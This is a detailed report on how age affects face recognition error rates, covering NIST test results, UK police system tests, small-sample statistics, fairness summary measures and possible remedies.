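The study's annexes on database searches cover race and sex but not age. NIST's *Implications for 1:N* (2022) can partly fill the gap, because it extends the earlier formula for searches to a database of several groups. For a person in group i, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

FPIRᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of people in the database who belong to group j, FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between groups i and j, and Π means the product of the terms for all the groups. Each FMRᵢⱼ is one cell of a cross-age heat map.

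If a database holds 100 Polish women from each of the five age groups, an imperial_002 search for a 70-year-old Polish woman who isn't in the database has about a 12% chance of returning a false match. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 200 women over 50. For a 25-year-old, the chance of a false match is about 1%.

If all 500 women in the database are instead aged 20 to 35, the 25-year-old's chance rises to about 2% and the 70-year-old's drops below 0.1%. The make-up of the database can therefore reverse the difference between age groups, even with the same matcher and threshold.

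The formula doesn't apply to every search algorithm, and Grother and colleagues found a few with no detectable differences in false positives between groups.

### What NIST publishes on age now

NIST's table of demographic results for verification, last updated on 5 March 2025, has a column that compares older people with young adults for each algorithm:

age ratio = FMR at 65 and over ÷ FMR at 20 to 35

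Each of the two rates is a geometric mean over ten groups, one for each combination of two sexes and five regions of birth. NIST ranks algorithms by how close the ratio is to 1. Age also affects the table's other summaries of false matches, because they cover 50 groups that combine sex, region and five age ranges.

For the 2019 version of the Imperial College algorithm, a similar calculation with the six countries above gives a ratio of about 8.7. This combines a 17-fold increase for women with a 4.4-fold increase for men, so a single ratio can greatly understate the increase for women. The ratio also doesn't indicate how a current product would perform, because algorithms differ greatly and developers replace them often.

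An algorithm can have a ratio near 1 and still often mistake older people for someone else, if it makes this error equally often in both age groups. The table's columns for the best and worst FMR in any group show the error rates themselves.

The same page has a table of false non-matches from comparing border photographs with good portraits at an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. It gives the best and worst FNMR by region of birth but doesn't break the results down by age. Someone choosing an algorithm can therefore check whether it confuses older strangers more often than younger ones, but not whether it rejects older travellers more often.

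For database searches, the published tables do not break down either type of error by age. They divide adults into eight groups, by sex and four regions of birth. NIST writes in its guide to these results, updated on 22 December 2025, that age "has an effect too but this is not considered here". The tables are based on 858,098 search photographs of 654,431 people. NIST has some search results by age, including the misses by age at enrolment in Grother's teaching slides, but does not include them in its regular comparison of algorithms.

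Age was also easy to overlook in NIST's 2019 announcement. It appears in the title but in none of the five broader findings listed there.

### Tests of British police systems

The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the face recognition software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use for live recognition from cameras, searches with existing images, and searches that an officer starts on the spot. The test plan was meant to reveal any effect of age, race or sex, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. The laboratory later used the same method and dataset to test another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4.

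A later test, of the software behind the Police National Database, brought a difference between age groups to public attention. Specially trained operators in every force use this software to compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the version in use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, and found statistically significant differences in error rates by age group, race and sex, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

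In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe the facial recognition system as biased against young people, among other groups. This reported age bias is in the opposite direction to NIST's usual finding on false matches.

Several things could explain this. "Biased against" might refer to missed matches, which NIST also found more often among younger people in mugshots. Cognitec's algorithm might behave differently from most of those that NIST tested. Or the database might contain many more young people than old ones. Imperial_002's FMR was about four or five times as high for men over 65 as for men aged 20 to 35, so with that algorithm, having more than about five young men in the database for every older one could reverse the pattern.

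The result also concerns old software. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. For a new national matching service, the Home Office plans to use an algorithm from another company, Idemia, which the laboratory has also tested.

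## How few older subjects the tests contain

Women over 50 are nearly absent from MORPH, and the datasets open to outside researchers contain few people over 70. With so few people, a study can easily miss a real difference between age groups or report one that arose by chance. Counting image pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same few people appear in many pairs. NIST's much larger collections solve much of this problem for false matches, but they help less with false non-matches among the very old.

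### Older people in each dataset

MORPH's group aged 50 to 70 contains 1,074 people, but only 127 of them are women. Albiero and colleagues had 286 photographs of the 93 African-American women and 112 of the 34 Caucasian women, so their separate results by race and sex cover only men.

The MORPH study's results for everyone over 50 are mostly results for men, who make up 88% of that group. In NIST's figures for the Imperial College algorithm, the false match rate (FMR) rose far more steeply with age for women than for men. If the matchers tested on MORPH behave similarly, the study understates the problem for older women.

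The study has no group above 70, and neither does the 2012 study of Florida mugshots. In both, "older people" means people in their fifties and sixties.

FG-NET, another dataset often used to study facial ageing, is much smaller. Deb and colleagues count 1,002 photographs of 82 people in it, and only 23 of the photographs show anyone over 50. Those 23 make just 253 pairs, including both genuine and impostor pairs.

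The subjects in Deb and colleagues' two large sets of mugshots had average ages of 31 and 33, and the oldest were 83 and 78. These maximum ages show only that each set contained at least one person that old.

Laboratory studies with volunteers are even smaller. One study in NIST's 2019 review of earlier work had 363 adults and found that false match rates varied about tenfold with age, sex and race. Dividing those adults by two sexes, two races and three age groups would leave about 30 people in each group.

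### What a test with no errors can show

A modern matcher may make no errors on a small group. By the rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If each trial has a probability p of an error, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

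*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) contains one of the few analyses of false non-matches that separates the very old from other adults. It divides pairs of visa photographs of the same person into 14 age groups. The photographs in each pair were taken less than five years apart, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of the person's age rather than the time between photographs. The false non-match rate (FNMR) was highest among children and fell throughout life.

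The last part of this trend, which seems to favor older people, rests on very little data. Most age groups had thousands of genuine pairs, but the group up to age 4 had 149 and the group over 72 had 124. Grother and colleagues warn that the small sample may have affected the result for the oldest group. Each algorithm also had one threshold for all ages, so a low FNMR among older people may have come with a high FMR.

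An algorithm that missed none of the 124 pairs could still have a true FNMR of 3/124, or 2.4%. One with a true FNMR of 1% would have a 29% chance of missing none. The measured rate can also be too high, because a single pair wrongly labelled as the same person would add 0.8 percentage points.

The error bars may not show this uncertainty. Grother and colleagues made them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples, with replacement, from the observed scores and measuring how much the result varies. If none of the 124 pairs scores below the threshold, no pair in any resample will either, so the error bar has no width even though the estimate is uncertain.

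*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017), an earlier edition of the same report, excluded countries with fewer than 140 people from its comparison of false non-match rates by country of birth. The group over 72 had fewer than 140 genuine pairs, so it would not have met that standard.

More accurate matchers need larger tests. By 2023 one company's FNMR was below 0.2%. To show that a matcher does as well on older people, a tester would need at least 1,500 independent genuine pairs with no misses. Comparing two age groups takes far more pairs. If the true rates were 0.2% for younger people and 0.4% for older people, a test would need about 12,000 independent pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even MORPH 5, with perhaps 8,000 people over 50, would be too small if each person counted as one trial.

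### How many false matches to expect

Impostor pairs are much easier to collect than genuine pairs, because a tester can compare each photograph with every photograph of someone else. A set of n photographs makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, nearly all of them impostor pairs. The table shows how many false matches to expect in MORPH's oldest group if the true FMR is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

| Ages 50–70 in MORPH | People | Photographs | Pairs | False matches at 1 in 10,000 | False matches at 1 in 1,000,000 |
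| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1,074 | 3,622 | 6,560,000 | 656 | 6.6 |
| African-American men | 726 | 2,387 | 2,850,000 | 285 | 2.8 |
| Caucasian men | 221 | 837 | 350,000 | 35 | 0.3 |
| African-American women | 93 | 286 | 40,800 | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| Caucasian women | 34 | 112 | 6,200 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The 285 false matches for African-American men at 1 in 10,000 are enough to estimate their FMR, but the four for African-American women are not. Even if the pairs were independent, chance could easily have produced one false match or eight instead of four, and the resulting estimates would differ by a factor of eight.

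For Caucasian women, the most likely result is no false matches. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent with an FMR as high as 1 in 2,000, five times the intended rate. A researcher could not sensibly set a separate threshold for these women either, because that threshold would depend on the one or two most similar-looking pairs.

At 1 in 1,000,000, no group in the table has enough pairs.

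### Why a million pairs are not a million independent trials

These calculations are still too optimistic because they treat every pair as independent evidence. If one of the 34 Caucasian women has a face, or a badly lit photograph, that gets high scores against strangers, she alone could produce several false matches, since she appears in about 6% of the group's impostor pairs. Another sample of 34 women might not include anyone like her.

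NIST looked for this kind of concentration in the 2017 edition. Grother and colleagues removed visa photographs, starting with those that caused the most false matches, and plotted how quickly the FMR fell. A steep fall means that certain photographs cause many of the errors. They also note that the number of faces behind a set of impostor scores is roughly the square root of the number of scores. Their smallest comparison between two world regions had 135,000 scores, which suggests only a few hundred faces on each side.

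Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, work out how much this matters. For G people with the same number of photographs each, the variance of the estimated FMR is:

variance = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

V measures how much the false match rate varies from one pair of people to another, and C is the covariance between two pairs that have one person in common. If the pairs were independent, C would be zero and only the first term would remain. The first term is inversely proportional to the square of the number of people, while the second is inversely proportional to the number itself, so the second term dominates in a large test.

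As an invented example, suppose C is 1% of V. With 1,074 people, the true variance is then 22 times the variance calculated by assuming independence, and the margin of error is nearly five times as wide. The 576,000 possible pairs of people contain about as much information as 26,000 independent pairs.

Genuine pairs have a similar problem, because someone with two photographs contributes one pair while someone with ten contributes 45. An FNMR that counts every pair equally therefore depends heavily on the people the police photographed most often. Fogliato and colleagues note that these people may be easier to recognise because their photographs are more up to date.

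### Resampling people instead of pairs

The usual remedy is to resample people. For false non-matches, the researcher draws people at random with replacement and includes all of each person's genuine pairs. If a person has 45 pairs, all 45 enter or leave the sample together, so the spread of the results reflects how much the FNMR depends on who happens to be in the dataset.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for false matches because each pair involves two people. One common method, the subsets bootstrap, draws people at random but compares each of them with everyone in the original dataset, so only one side of each pair varies. According to the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues, this captures about a quarter of the variance in a large test where most of the variance comes from pairs that share a person, so the intervals are about half as wide as they should be. A better method, the vertex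 bootstrap, draws people at random and compares them only with one another.

The method used to compute confidence intervals can make two equally accurate matchers appear to differ. In one simulation, Fogliato and colleagues compared two such matchers on 50 invented people with five images each. Three of the six methods they tried gave intervals that could lead a researcher to conclude that one matcher was worse. The same mistake could make a matcher seem worse on one age group than another.

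No form of bootstrap works well when errors are very rare, for the reason seen with the 124 visa pairs. Fogliato and colleagues instead recommend a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that gives a sensible range even when there are no errors. They adjust it by replacing the number of pairs with an effective number of independent trials. This effective number is at least the number of people for the FNMR, and at least half the number of people for the FMR, which is how many pairs a researcher could form without using anyone twice.

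With no errors and N effective trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.84/(N + 3.84). For the FMR of MORPH's 34 older Caucasian women, the minimum N is 17, which puts the upper end at 18%. That figure is very cautious. The rule of three gives 1 in 2,000, which is too optimistic because it treats all 6,200 pairs as independent. Neither figure helps much in judging a matcher that should make one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

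Fogliato and colleagues also tested the methods on real photographs from a commercial edition of MORPH, with about 400,000 images of 65,000 people. They repeatedly drew samples of 50 people, about the number of older women of either race in Albiero and colleagues' data, and checked how often each interval contained the error rate measured on a much larger sample. When the true FMR was 1 in 10,000 or the true FNMR was 1 in 1,000, the bootstrap intervals missed the true rate far too often, and the adjusted Wilson intervals did better.

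Even the Wilson intervals were sometimes too narrow, for example when the FNMR was 1 in 100. This may be because the formulas assume that different people's photographs are unrelated. Mugshots taken on the same day may share a camera, background and lighting, which could make strangers' photographs resemble each other. Adding more people from the same police station would not fully solve that problem.

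### Broad age groups hide the oldest people

NIST's current comparison of false match rates, like its 2019 study, puts everyone aged 65 and over into one group. An 85-year-old's skin, teeth and weight may have changed for two decades longer than a 65-year-old's, but both people contribute to the same figure.

A high error rate among the very old can have little effect on the overall rate for such a group. Suppose 10% of the people are over 80. If the tester pairs people at random within the group, only 1% of the pairs have two people over 80. Even if those pairs have ten times the FMR of all the others, the group's FMR rises by only 9%. The same tenfold increase in the FNMR would nearly double the group's rate, because a genuine pair is two images of one person, so about 10% of genuine pairs would show someone over 80. The group's rate would still not show who was affected.

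Broad age groups can also distort comparisons between men and women. Women live longer on average, so the women in a group from 65 to 99 may be older than the men. If so, the age difference could explain some of the steeper rise in women's false match rates, but it seems unlikely to explain most of a difference as large as the one for the Imperial College algorithm.

The visa photographs show older ages in slightly more detail. For that algorithm, the FMR was only about 30% higher for people over 72 than for those aged 64 to 72, which suggests no sudden jump in the early seventies. But the last group is open-ended too, so a jump at 85 could still go unnoticed.

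### Guessed ages put people in the wrong group

Photographs from the web can supply more older faces, but they rarely come with a date of birth. Albiero and colleagues chose MORPH because, as far as they knew, no other available dataset combined recorded ages, enough people of different ages and consistent photographs. Some of MORPH's recorded ages are wrong, but the researchers could find and correct many of the errors.

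When ages are missing, researchers have to estimate them. Lu and colleagues' study of web photographs used crowd workers' guesses, and it is unclear how accurate those were. Software can also estimate ages, but it may be much less accurate on a new collection. The age predictor that Albiero and colleagues used on training images was off by an average of 4.1 years in its validation test and 8.55 years on MORPH.

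An error of that size matters most when a small age group is next to a much larger one. Suppose that software wrongly moved a fifth of MORPH's 6,532 people aged 30 to 49 into the oldest group and wrongly removed a fifth of the 1,074 people who belong there. About 60% of the people in that group would then be under 50. If VGGFace2 missed 9.5% of genuine pairs for the people who belong in the oldest group and 3.1% for the others, as in the MORPH experiment, its miss rate for the mixed group would be about 5.6%, and the measured gap between the age groups would be less than half the real one.

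Guessed ages can also make a difference look larger. People and software judge age partly by wrinkles and sagging skin, so a group labelled "over 50" may contain unusually many people who look old for their age. If those features raise the similarity scores between strangers, the group's FMR will be higher than the rate for people who are really over 50. This could affect Geradts's result for people over 50 in FairFace.

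### What government collections can and cannot settle

NIST's 2019 study was far larger than any test on MORPH. Its main test of false matches included 696,288 people from 24 countries. If they were spread evenly across the countries, two sexes and five age groups, each combination of country, sex and age group would contain about 2,900 people and 4.2 million possible pairs.

The oldest groups are probably much smaller than that, but they may still be large enough to measure how often algorithms falsely match strangers. Even 290 women make about 42,000 pairs. The Imperial College algorithm's false match rate for women over 65 ranged from 1 in 1,050 in Poland to 1 in 30 in China, which would produce between 40 and 1,400 false matches in that many pairs. High error rates are easier to measure than low ones, so a shortage of older people is unlikely to explain NIST's finding that many algorithms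 falsely match older strangers more often.

Large collections help less with measuring false non-matches. The visa analysis used about ten billion impostor scores but had only 124 genuine pairs for people over 72. One photograph of an 80-year-old can go into thousands of impostor pairs, but a genuine pair requires a second photograph of the same person. Few people apply for a visa twice at that age, and those who do are probably healthier than many others their age.

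NIST could fill this gap with the air-travel photographs from Grother and colleagues' later search test, which had equal numbers of searches in each age group. It could publish separate FNMRs for people in their sixties, seventies and eighties, with the number of people in each group.

Outside researchers cannot do this themselves. Deb and colleagues could not release the mugshots they used for privacy reasons, and they argue that a meaningful study of ageing needs data on a scale that only government agencies have. Outsiders also cannot inspect the photographs on which NIST runs developers' algorithms. The privacy concerns are legitimate, but without access to the photographs, other researchers can't look for duplicates, wrong birth dates or mislabelled people, as they did with MORPH. In a group of 124 pairs, one or two such mistakes could change the result.

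## What unequal error rates by age mean for fairness

Many matchers give higher similarity scores to pairs of older strangers than to pairs of younger ones, so the main risk for older people is that the software mistakes someone else for them. How much harm this does depends on what the system is used for. In NIST's 2019 results, false match rates (FMRs) differed more between regions of birth than between age groups. These effects also compound. With one algorithm, older women from China had about a thousand times the FMR of young men from Poland. All the remedies have drawbacks, and several have never been tested on older faces.

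### Who bears each error

When a bank checks a customer's face before opening an account, a false non-match shuts out the customer and a false match lets in somebody else. A second attempt helps if the first failed because of a blink or bad light, but much less if the reference photograph is out of date or the person's scores are always low. Suppose a matcher misses 1% of genuine pairs. Two attempts leave 1 customer in 10,000 locked out if every miss is bad luck, but 1 in 100 if every miss comes from the customer's reference photograph.

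A high false match rate (FMR) does harm only when an impostor tries to get in. With imperial_002, the Imperial College algorithm, the FMR was 1 in 1,050 for Polish women over 65 and 1 in 30 for Chinese women over 65. If 100 impostors each tried to enter the account of another woman of the same age group and country, the expected number of successes would be about 0.1 for the Polish women and about three for the Chinese women.

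The most likely impostor may also be someone close to the victim, such as a sister or another resident of the same care home. Grother and colleagues point out that people often have access to the documents of others who share their age, sex and ethnicity. Relatives are a particular problem because they look alike. In NIST's tests, identical twins always produced false matches at any practical threshold.

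In a database search, a false match can harm someone who never chose to use the system. NIST notes that it can affect the person being searched for, the person in the database, or both. A live surveillance system might lead guards to throw an innocent person out of a sports arena, or police to detain them. NIST cites the real case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2023 that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using such systems for five years. NIST gives no ages for the people affected, so the case is not evidence that age affects false matches.

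A missed match in a search can benefit the person searched for. If someone is refused a visa and reapplies under a second name, a failed search helps the applicant and harms the country.

In police searches without a threshold, the software returns the same number of candidates whatever the suspect's age, so a difference in scores can matter only by influencing the person who reviews the candidates. Grother and colleagues suggest that regularly seeing higher scores for one group might come to influence reviewers. An earlier study of fingerprint examiners found little evidence that scores influenced them, but the order of the candidates did affect their errors.

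### Age compared with region of birth and sex

In the 2019 study, the FMR varied most by region of birth, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between groups. For pairs of the same sex and country but any age, the algorithm imperial_002 had an FMR of 4.6 in 100,000 for Polish people and 240 in 100,000 for Vietnamese people, about fifty times as high. Women's FMRs were two to five times men's, depending on the algorithm, country and age.

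Grother and colleagues don't give a similar range for age. In the six countries on the heat map for the algorithm imperial_002, the false match rate (FMR) for people over 65 was on average about 17 times the rate at ages 20 to 35 for women, and 4.4 times for men. With this algorithm, the age differences were larger than the usual difference between the sexes, but smaller than the largest differences between countries.

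The heat maps for this algorithm also show how the three effects combine. The table gives each group's FMR as a multiple of the rate for Polish men aged 20 to 35. Both people in each pair belong to the same group.

| Country of birth | Men 20–35 | Men over 65 | Women 20–35 | Women over 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 31 |
| China | 35 | 170 | 41 | 1,100 |

If the effects of age, sex and region simply multiplied, one could predict the rate for older Chinese women from the first row and first column. Being Chinese multiplies the rate by 35, being over 65 by 3 and being a woman by 1.4, for a combined factor of about 150. The measured figure is about seven times higher, so a test that reported age, sex and region separately would badly understate the risk to this group.

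These figures describe one algorithm, imperial_002, and others behave differently. For example, several algorithms developed in China had low FMRs for East Asian faces. But an analysis by Sarridis and colleagues, cited in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), also found larger errors for some combined groups, such as older African women.

### Summing up inequality in one number

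With two sexes, five age groups and five regions, a tester has 50 false match rates to report for each algorithm. In 2022 NIST published a draft report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NIST IR 8429), on how to condense these rates. Much of the draft explains the advantages and limitations of different statistics, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST's current tables include two of these statistics, which also appear in ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, the international standard for reporting differences in biometric performance between groups.

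The first is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

worst over geometric mean = max(eᵢ) / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ)^(1/n)

Here eᵢ is the error rate of group i and n is the number of groups. The result is 1 if all the rates are equal.

The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is based on the differences between every pair of groups:

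Gini = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2n² × ē)

Here ē is the arithmetic mean of the rates. A value of 0 means that the groups have equal rates, and 1 means that a single group has all the errors. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) takes this version of the formula from the ISO standard. Öztürk and colleagues leave out the factor n/(n − 1), which gives lower values, so results from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same formula.

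Suppose five age groups, from youngest to oldest, have FMRs of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 8 in 100,000.

- The geometric mean is (1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 8)^(1/5) = 1.74 in 100,000, so the worst rate over the geometric mean is 8/1.74 = 4.6.
- The average is 2.6 in 100,000. The differences between groups add up to 60 when each pair counts in both directions, so the Gini coefficient is 1.25 × 60/(2 × 25 × 2.6) = 0.58. Without the factor n/(n − 1), it is 0.46.

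A tester who reported only the average FMR, 2.6 in 100,000, would meet a target of 3 in 100,000, even though the oldest group's rate is nearly three times that target. The average would be even lower if the test included few older people. If the oldest group supplied only 5% of the impostor pairs and the other four groups split the rest equally, the overall FMR would be 1.6 in 100,000.

Both summary measures would reveal a problem, but neither would show which group it affects. The results would be the same if the youngest group had the rate of 8 in 100,000. They would also be the same if every rate were ten times as high, because both measures are relative. Öztürk and colleagues found that inaccurate models can look fair because they make many errors in every group. The first measure also becomes undefined if a tester finds no false matches in a small group, because its denominator, the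 geometric mean, is then zero.

A summary measure is useful for sorting a long list of algorithms, but a buyer who cares about older users needs the error rates for each age group.

### Older faces in forensic evidence

Geradts's November 2026 study concerns forensic face recognition, where a high similarity score can help to convict someone. Forensic laboratories increasingly convert these scores into likelihood ratios. A ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as common among genuine pairs as among impostor pairs. The conversion, called calibration, depends on scores from pairs already known to be genuine or impostor. If a laboratory calibrates on a mixed population, the ratio will be too high for any group whose members tend to score highly against strangers.

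He found that people aged 50 and over in FairFace had 2.6 times the average false match rate, but their ages were annotators' guesses. With the same commercial system and photographs, women's rate was 2.5 times men's, and the highest rate for any race category was 8.7 times the lowest. As in NIST's results, race made the largest difference.

Geradts also tested the system on 4,991 artificial people, whose ages he chose in advance and checked with software, so he didn't have to guess them. In simulated surveillance video, those aged 60 to 74 had twice the average FMR. However, image generators can make the members of a group look too much alike, which raises the group's FMR. Geradts found this problem with some ancestry groups, and it could affect older faces too.

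Errors in the likelihood ratios were measured by ancestry, not by age. In surveillance images and video, using a single calibration for everyone overstated the evidence by about a factor of two, on average, for the worst-affected groups. On passport-style photographs, the differences between ancestry groups were negligible. A single calibration would also overstate the evidence against older suspects, but how much is unknown.

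### A higher threshold for everyone

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold until the worst-affected group meets the target. Grother and colleagues describe a system with a target FMR of 1 in 5,000 whose owner finds that one group's rate is five times as high. Raising the threshold lowers that group's rate to 1 in 5,000, but it increases the false non-match rate (FNMR) for everyone.

The size of the drawback depends on how far apart the genuine and impostor scores are. For younger people, the invented matcher's genuine scores average 6 and its impostor scores average 0. Older people's genuine scores are the same, but their impostor scores average 0.45. If all these sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the false match rate at a threshold of 3.54 is five times as high for older people as for younger people.

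| | Threshold of 3.54 | Threshold of 3.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FMR, younger people | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| FMR, older people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| FNMR, both groups | 0.7% | 2.2% |

The higher threshold triples the number of legitimate users rejected. If genuine scores averaged 8 instead of 6, the FNMR would stay below 1 in 30,000 at either threshold, so raising it would reject almost no additional legitimate users. ArcFace's results on MORPH were more like this second case. A higher threshold is probably the best first step for an accurate matcher with good, recent photographs, but with poor or old ones it could wrongly reject many people, including older people whose passport pictures are nearly ten years old.

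Grother and colleagues add that an owner may reasonably tolerate a high FMR in a group that rarely uses the system, such as elderly people entering a gym or nightclub. This makes sense for the owner, because having few older members means few break-ins through their accounts, but each older member's account is just as easy to enter however few there are. The argument also doesn't apply to a pension service, which should set its threshold using pairs of older people because most of its users are old.

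### Separate thresholds for each age group

Krishnapriya and colleagues suggested giving each demographic group its own threshold. In the example above, older people would get a threshold of 3.99 and everyone else would keep 3.54, so younger people would avoid the extra false non-matches.

Grother and colleagues object that the system would need to know each user's group, and that its owner would have to work out and maintain the thresholds. They also expect criminals to exploit the differences between thresholds. If the threshold were low for passports from certain countries, a black market in stolen ones might develop.

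These objections are weaker for age than for race or region of birth. A passport already records its holder's date of birth, so nobody has to assign the holder to a disputed category. If the threshold for people aged 50 to 65 were lower but set correctly, an impostor over 65 would gain little by stealing a passport from someone in that group. Among Polish women, imperial_002 made false matches between the two age groups only slightly more often than within the younger one.

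A stronger objection is that protecting older people this way would also wrongly reject them more often. With equal FMRs, the system in the example would have unequal FNMRs, rejecting 2.2% of genuine attempts by older people and 0.7% of those by younger people. Some older customers might prefer this to a greater risk of theft, but others would not, and a service that turns people away based on their age could face a legal challenge.

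Geradts rejects separate calibrations for similar reasons. A laboratory would have to establish which demographic group a suspect belongs to and use that label to calculate the strength of the evidence. In his tests, calibrating separately by ancestry also didn't improve the overall quality of the likelihood ratios.

He prefers score normalisation, which needs no labels. In the version called T-norm, the system also compares a photograph with photographs of a fixed set of strangers. It subtracts the average of those scores from the original comparison's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the strangers' scores. This lowers the score when someone's face scores highly against strangers in general. On real faces degraded to the quality of surveillance images, seven open-source matchers had false match rates 3.2 to 3.9 times as high in the worst race category as in the best. T-norm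 reduced these ratios to between 1.8 and 2.8.

Another version, which uses only the 100 most similar strangers, reduced the gap further. But on a separate set of real surveillance images, it made the evidence less safe, because 4–7% of pairs of different people received a likelihood ratio above 1. Geradts gives no results by age after normalisation. The method might work well for older faces because it corrects their high scores against strangers, but those high scores might not show up if the strangers used are mostly young.

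### Better training

Adjusting thresholds would be unnecessary if the matcher had similar FMRs for everyone. In NIST's study, the best evidence that this is partly achievable comes from algorithms developed in China. One of the most accurate, from Yitu, had FMRs near the intended level for both East Asian and West African people. Yitu had said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Grother and colleagues conclude that training data, or something else in how developers build their algorithms, can reduce some differences between groups. Other algorithms developed in China had high FMRs for East Asian people, so the developer's location alone doesn't ensure low FMRs for them.

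The experiments on MORPH did not establish how much it would help to train more on older faces. Linghu and colleagues report that balancing the training data by ethnicity isn't enough to produce the fairest matcher. They point out that balancing may improve a group's average impostor score, but false matches come from the extreme upper tail of the score distribution.

Their method works directly on the tail. For each training photograph, one version picks the ten most similar photographs of other people from the same ethnic group in the current batch, and trains the network to separate them from it. This version improved fairness most consistently, and its accuracy remained competitive. The researchers tested it only on ethnicity. Applying it to age would mean separating each 70-year-old from the most similar other 70-year-olds, and NIST found the most errors among adults when comparing different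 people of about that age. This would require a large training collection with reliable ages, which the usual collections of celebrity photographs lack.

Greater accuracy alone may not make a matcher fairer. The newest of the eight matchers that Geradts tested was the best on edited photographs and surveillance stills, but on video its likelihood ratios differed more between ancestry groups than those of any other matcher.

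### Better photographs and other kinds of check

Better photographs mainly reduce false non-matches. Grother and colleagues recommend closer compliance with photography standards and cameras that detect the face and adjust the exposure to it. This could help when a border camera photographs an older traveller at a bad angle. It would do little to reduce false matches, which NIST also found in good portraits.

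Automatic quality checks can also be unfair. Grother and colleagues cite a passport photo checker that rejected an Asian man's picture because of his eyes. A checker that misclassified drooping eyelids as closed eyes would also reject some older people's photos.

Higher-resolution images might reduce false matches. A method patented in 2004 tells identical twins apart by the texture of their skin beside the nose and above the eyebrows. Older skin has more lines and spots to compare, so the method might work especially well for older people, but this has not been tested. Many systems use images of 480 by 640 pixels or fewer, which are often too coarse for this method.

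A system could also check the iris. Grother and colleagues cite a 2019 study by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that false matches between irises were no more common among people of the same age, sex and race than among people in general. Some cameras can photograph the face and iris almost at once. If the system requires both to match, an impostor who resembles the victim will usually fail. But a genuine user can then be rejected by either check, and eye disease becomes more common with age.

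People the software rejects also need a way in that doesn't use their face, such as a check by a member of staff. This is the most direct remedy for being locked out, and it works whether the cause is age, an old photograph or an injury. It doesn't prevent false matches, because an impostor the software accepts never reaches staff. If the alternative is easy to cheat, impostors will use it instead of the software.

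### Whether the rules require results by age

In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups is tolerable in any biometric application. The 2024 ISO standard sets out how to report such differences but does not limit them.

Sources differ on what the standard requires. NIST says that it mandates both the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. Öztürk and colleagues say that it calls for differences and ratios between groups but does not prescribe a single measure of fairness. Both could be right if the standard requires several measures without preferring one. Using these measures does not guarantee results by age, since NIST applies them to database searches with groups based only on sex and region of birth.

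The EU AI Act classifies remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd, as high-risk, along with AI that helps the police evaluate evidence. According to Geradts, providers of these systems have to examine their data for possible bias, make it as representative as possible and document accuracy for relevant groups. Police forces that use the systems have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act's preamble mentions age as one of the grounds on which remote identification may be biased, so a provider would find it hard to argue that age is irrelevant. But these provisions do not require providers to publish the FMR and FNMR for people over 65.

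The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems also excludes those whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. This includes the verification that older people are most likely to encounter, at a bank or on a phone. A buyer who wants both error rates broken down by age, at the threshold in use, will usually have to require them in the contract.
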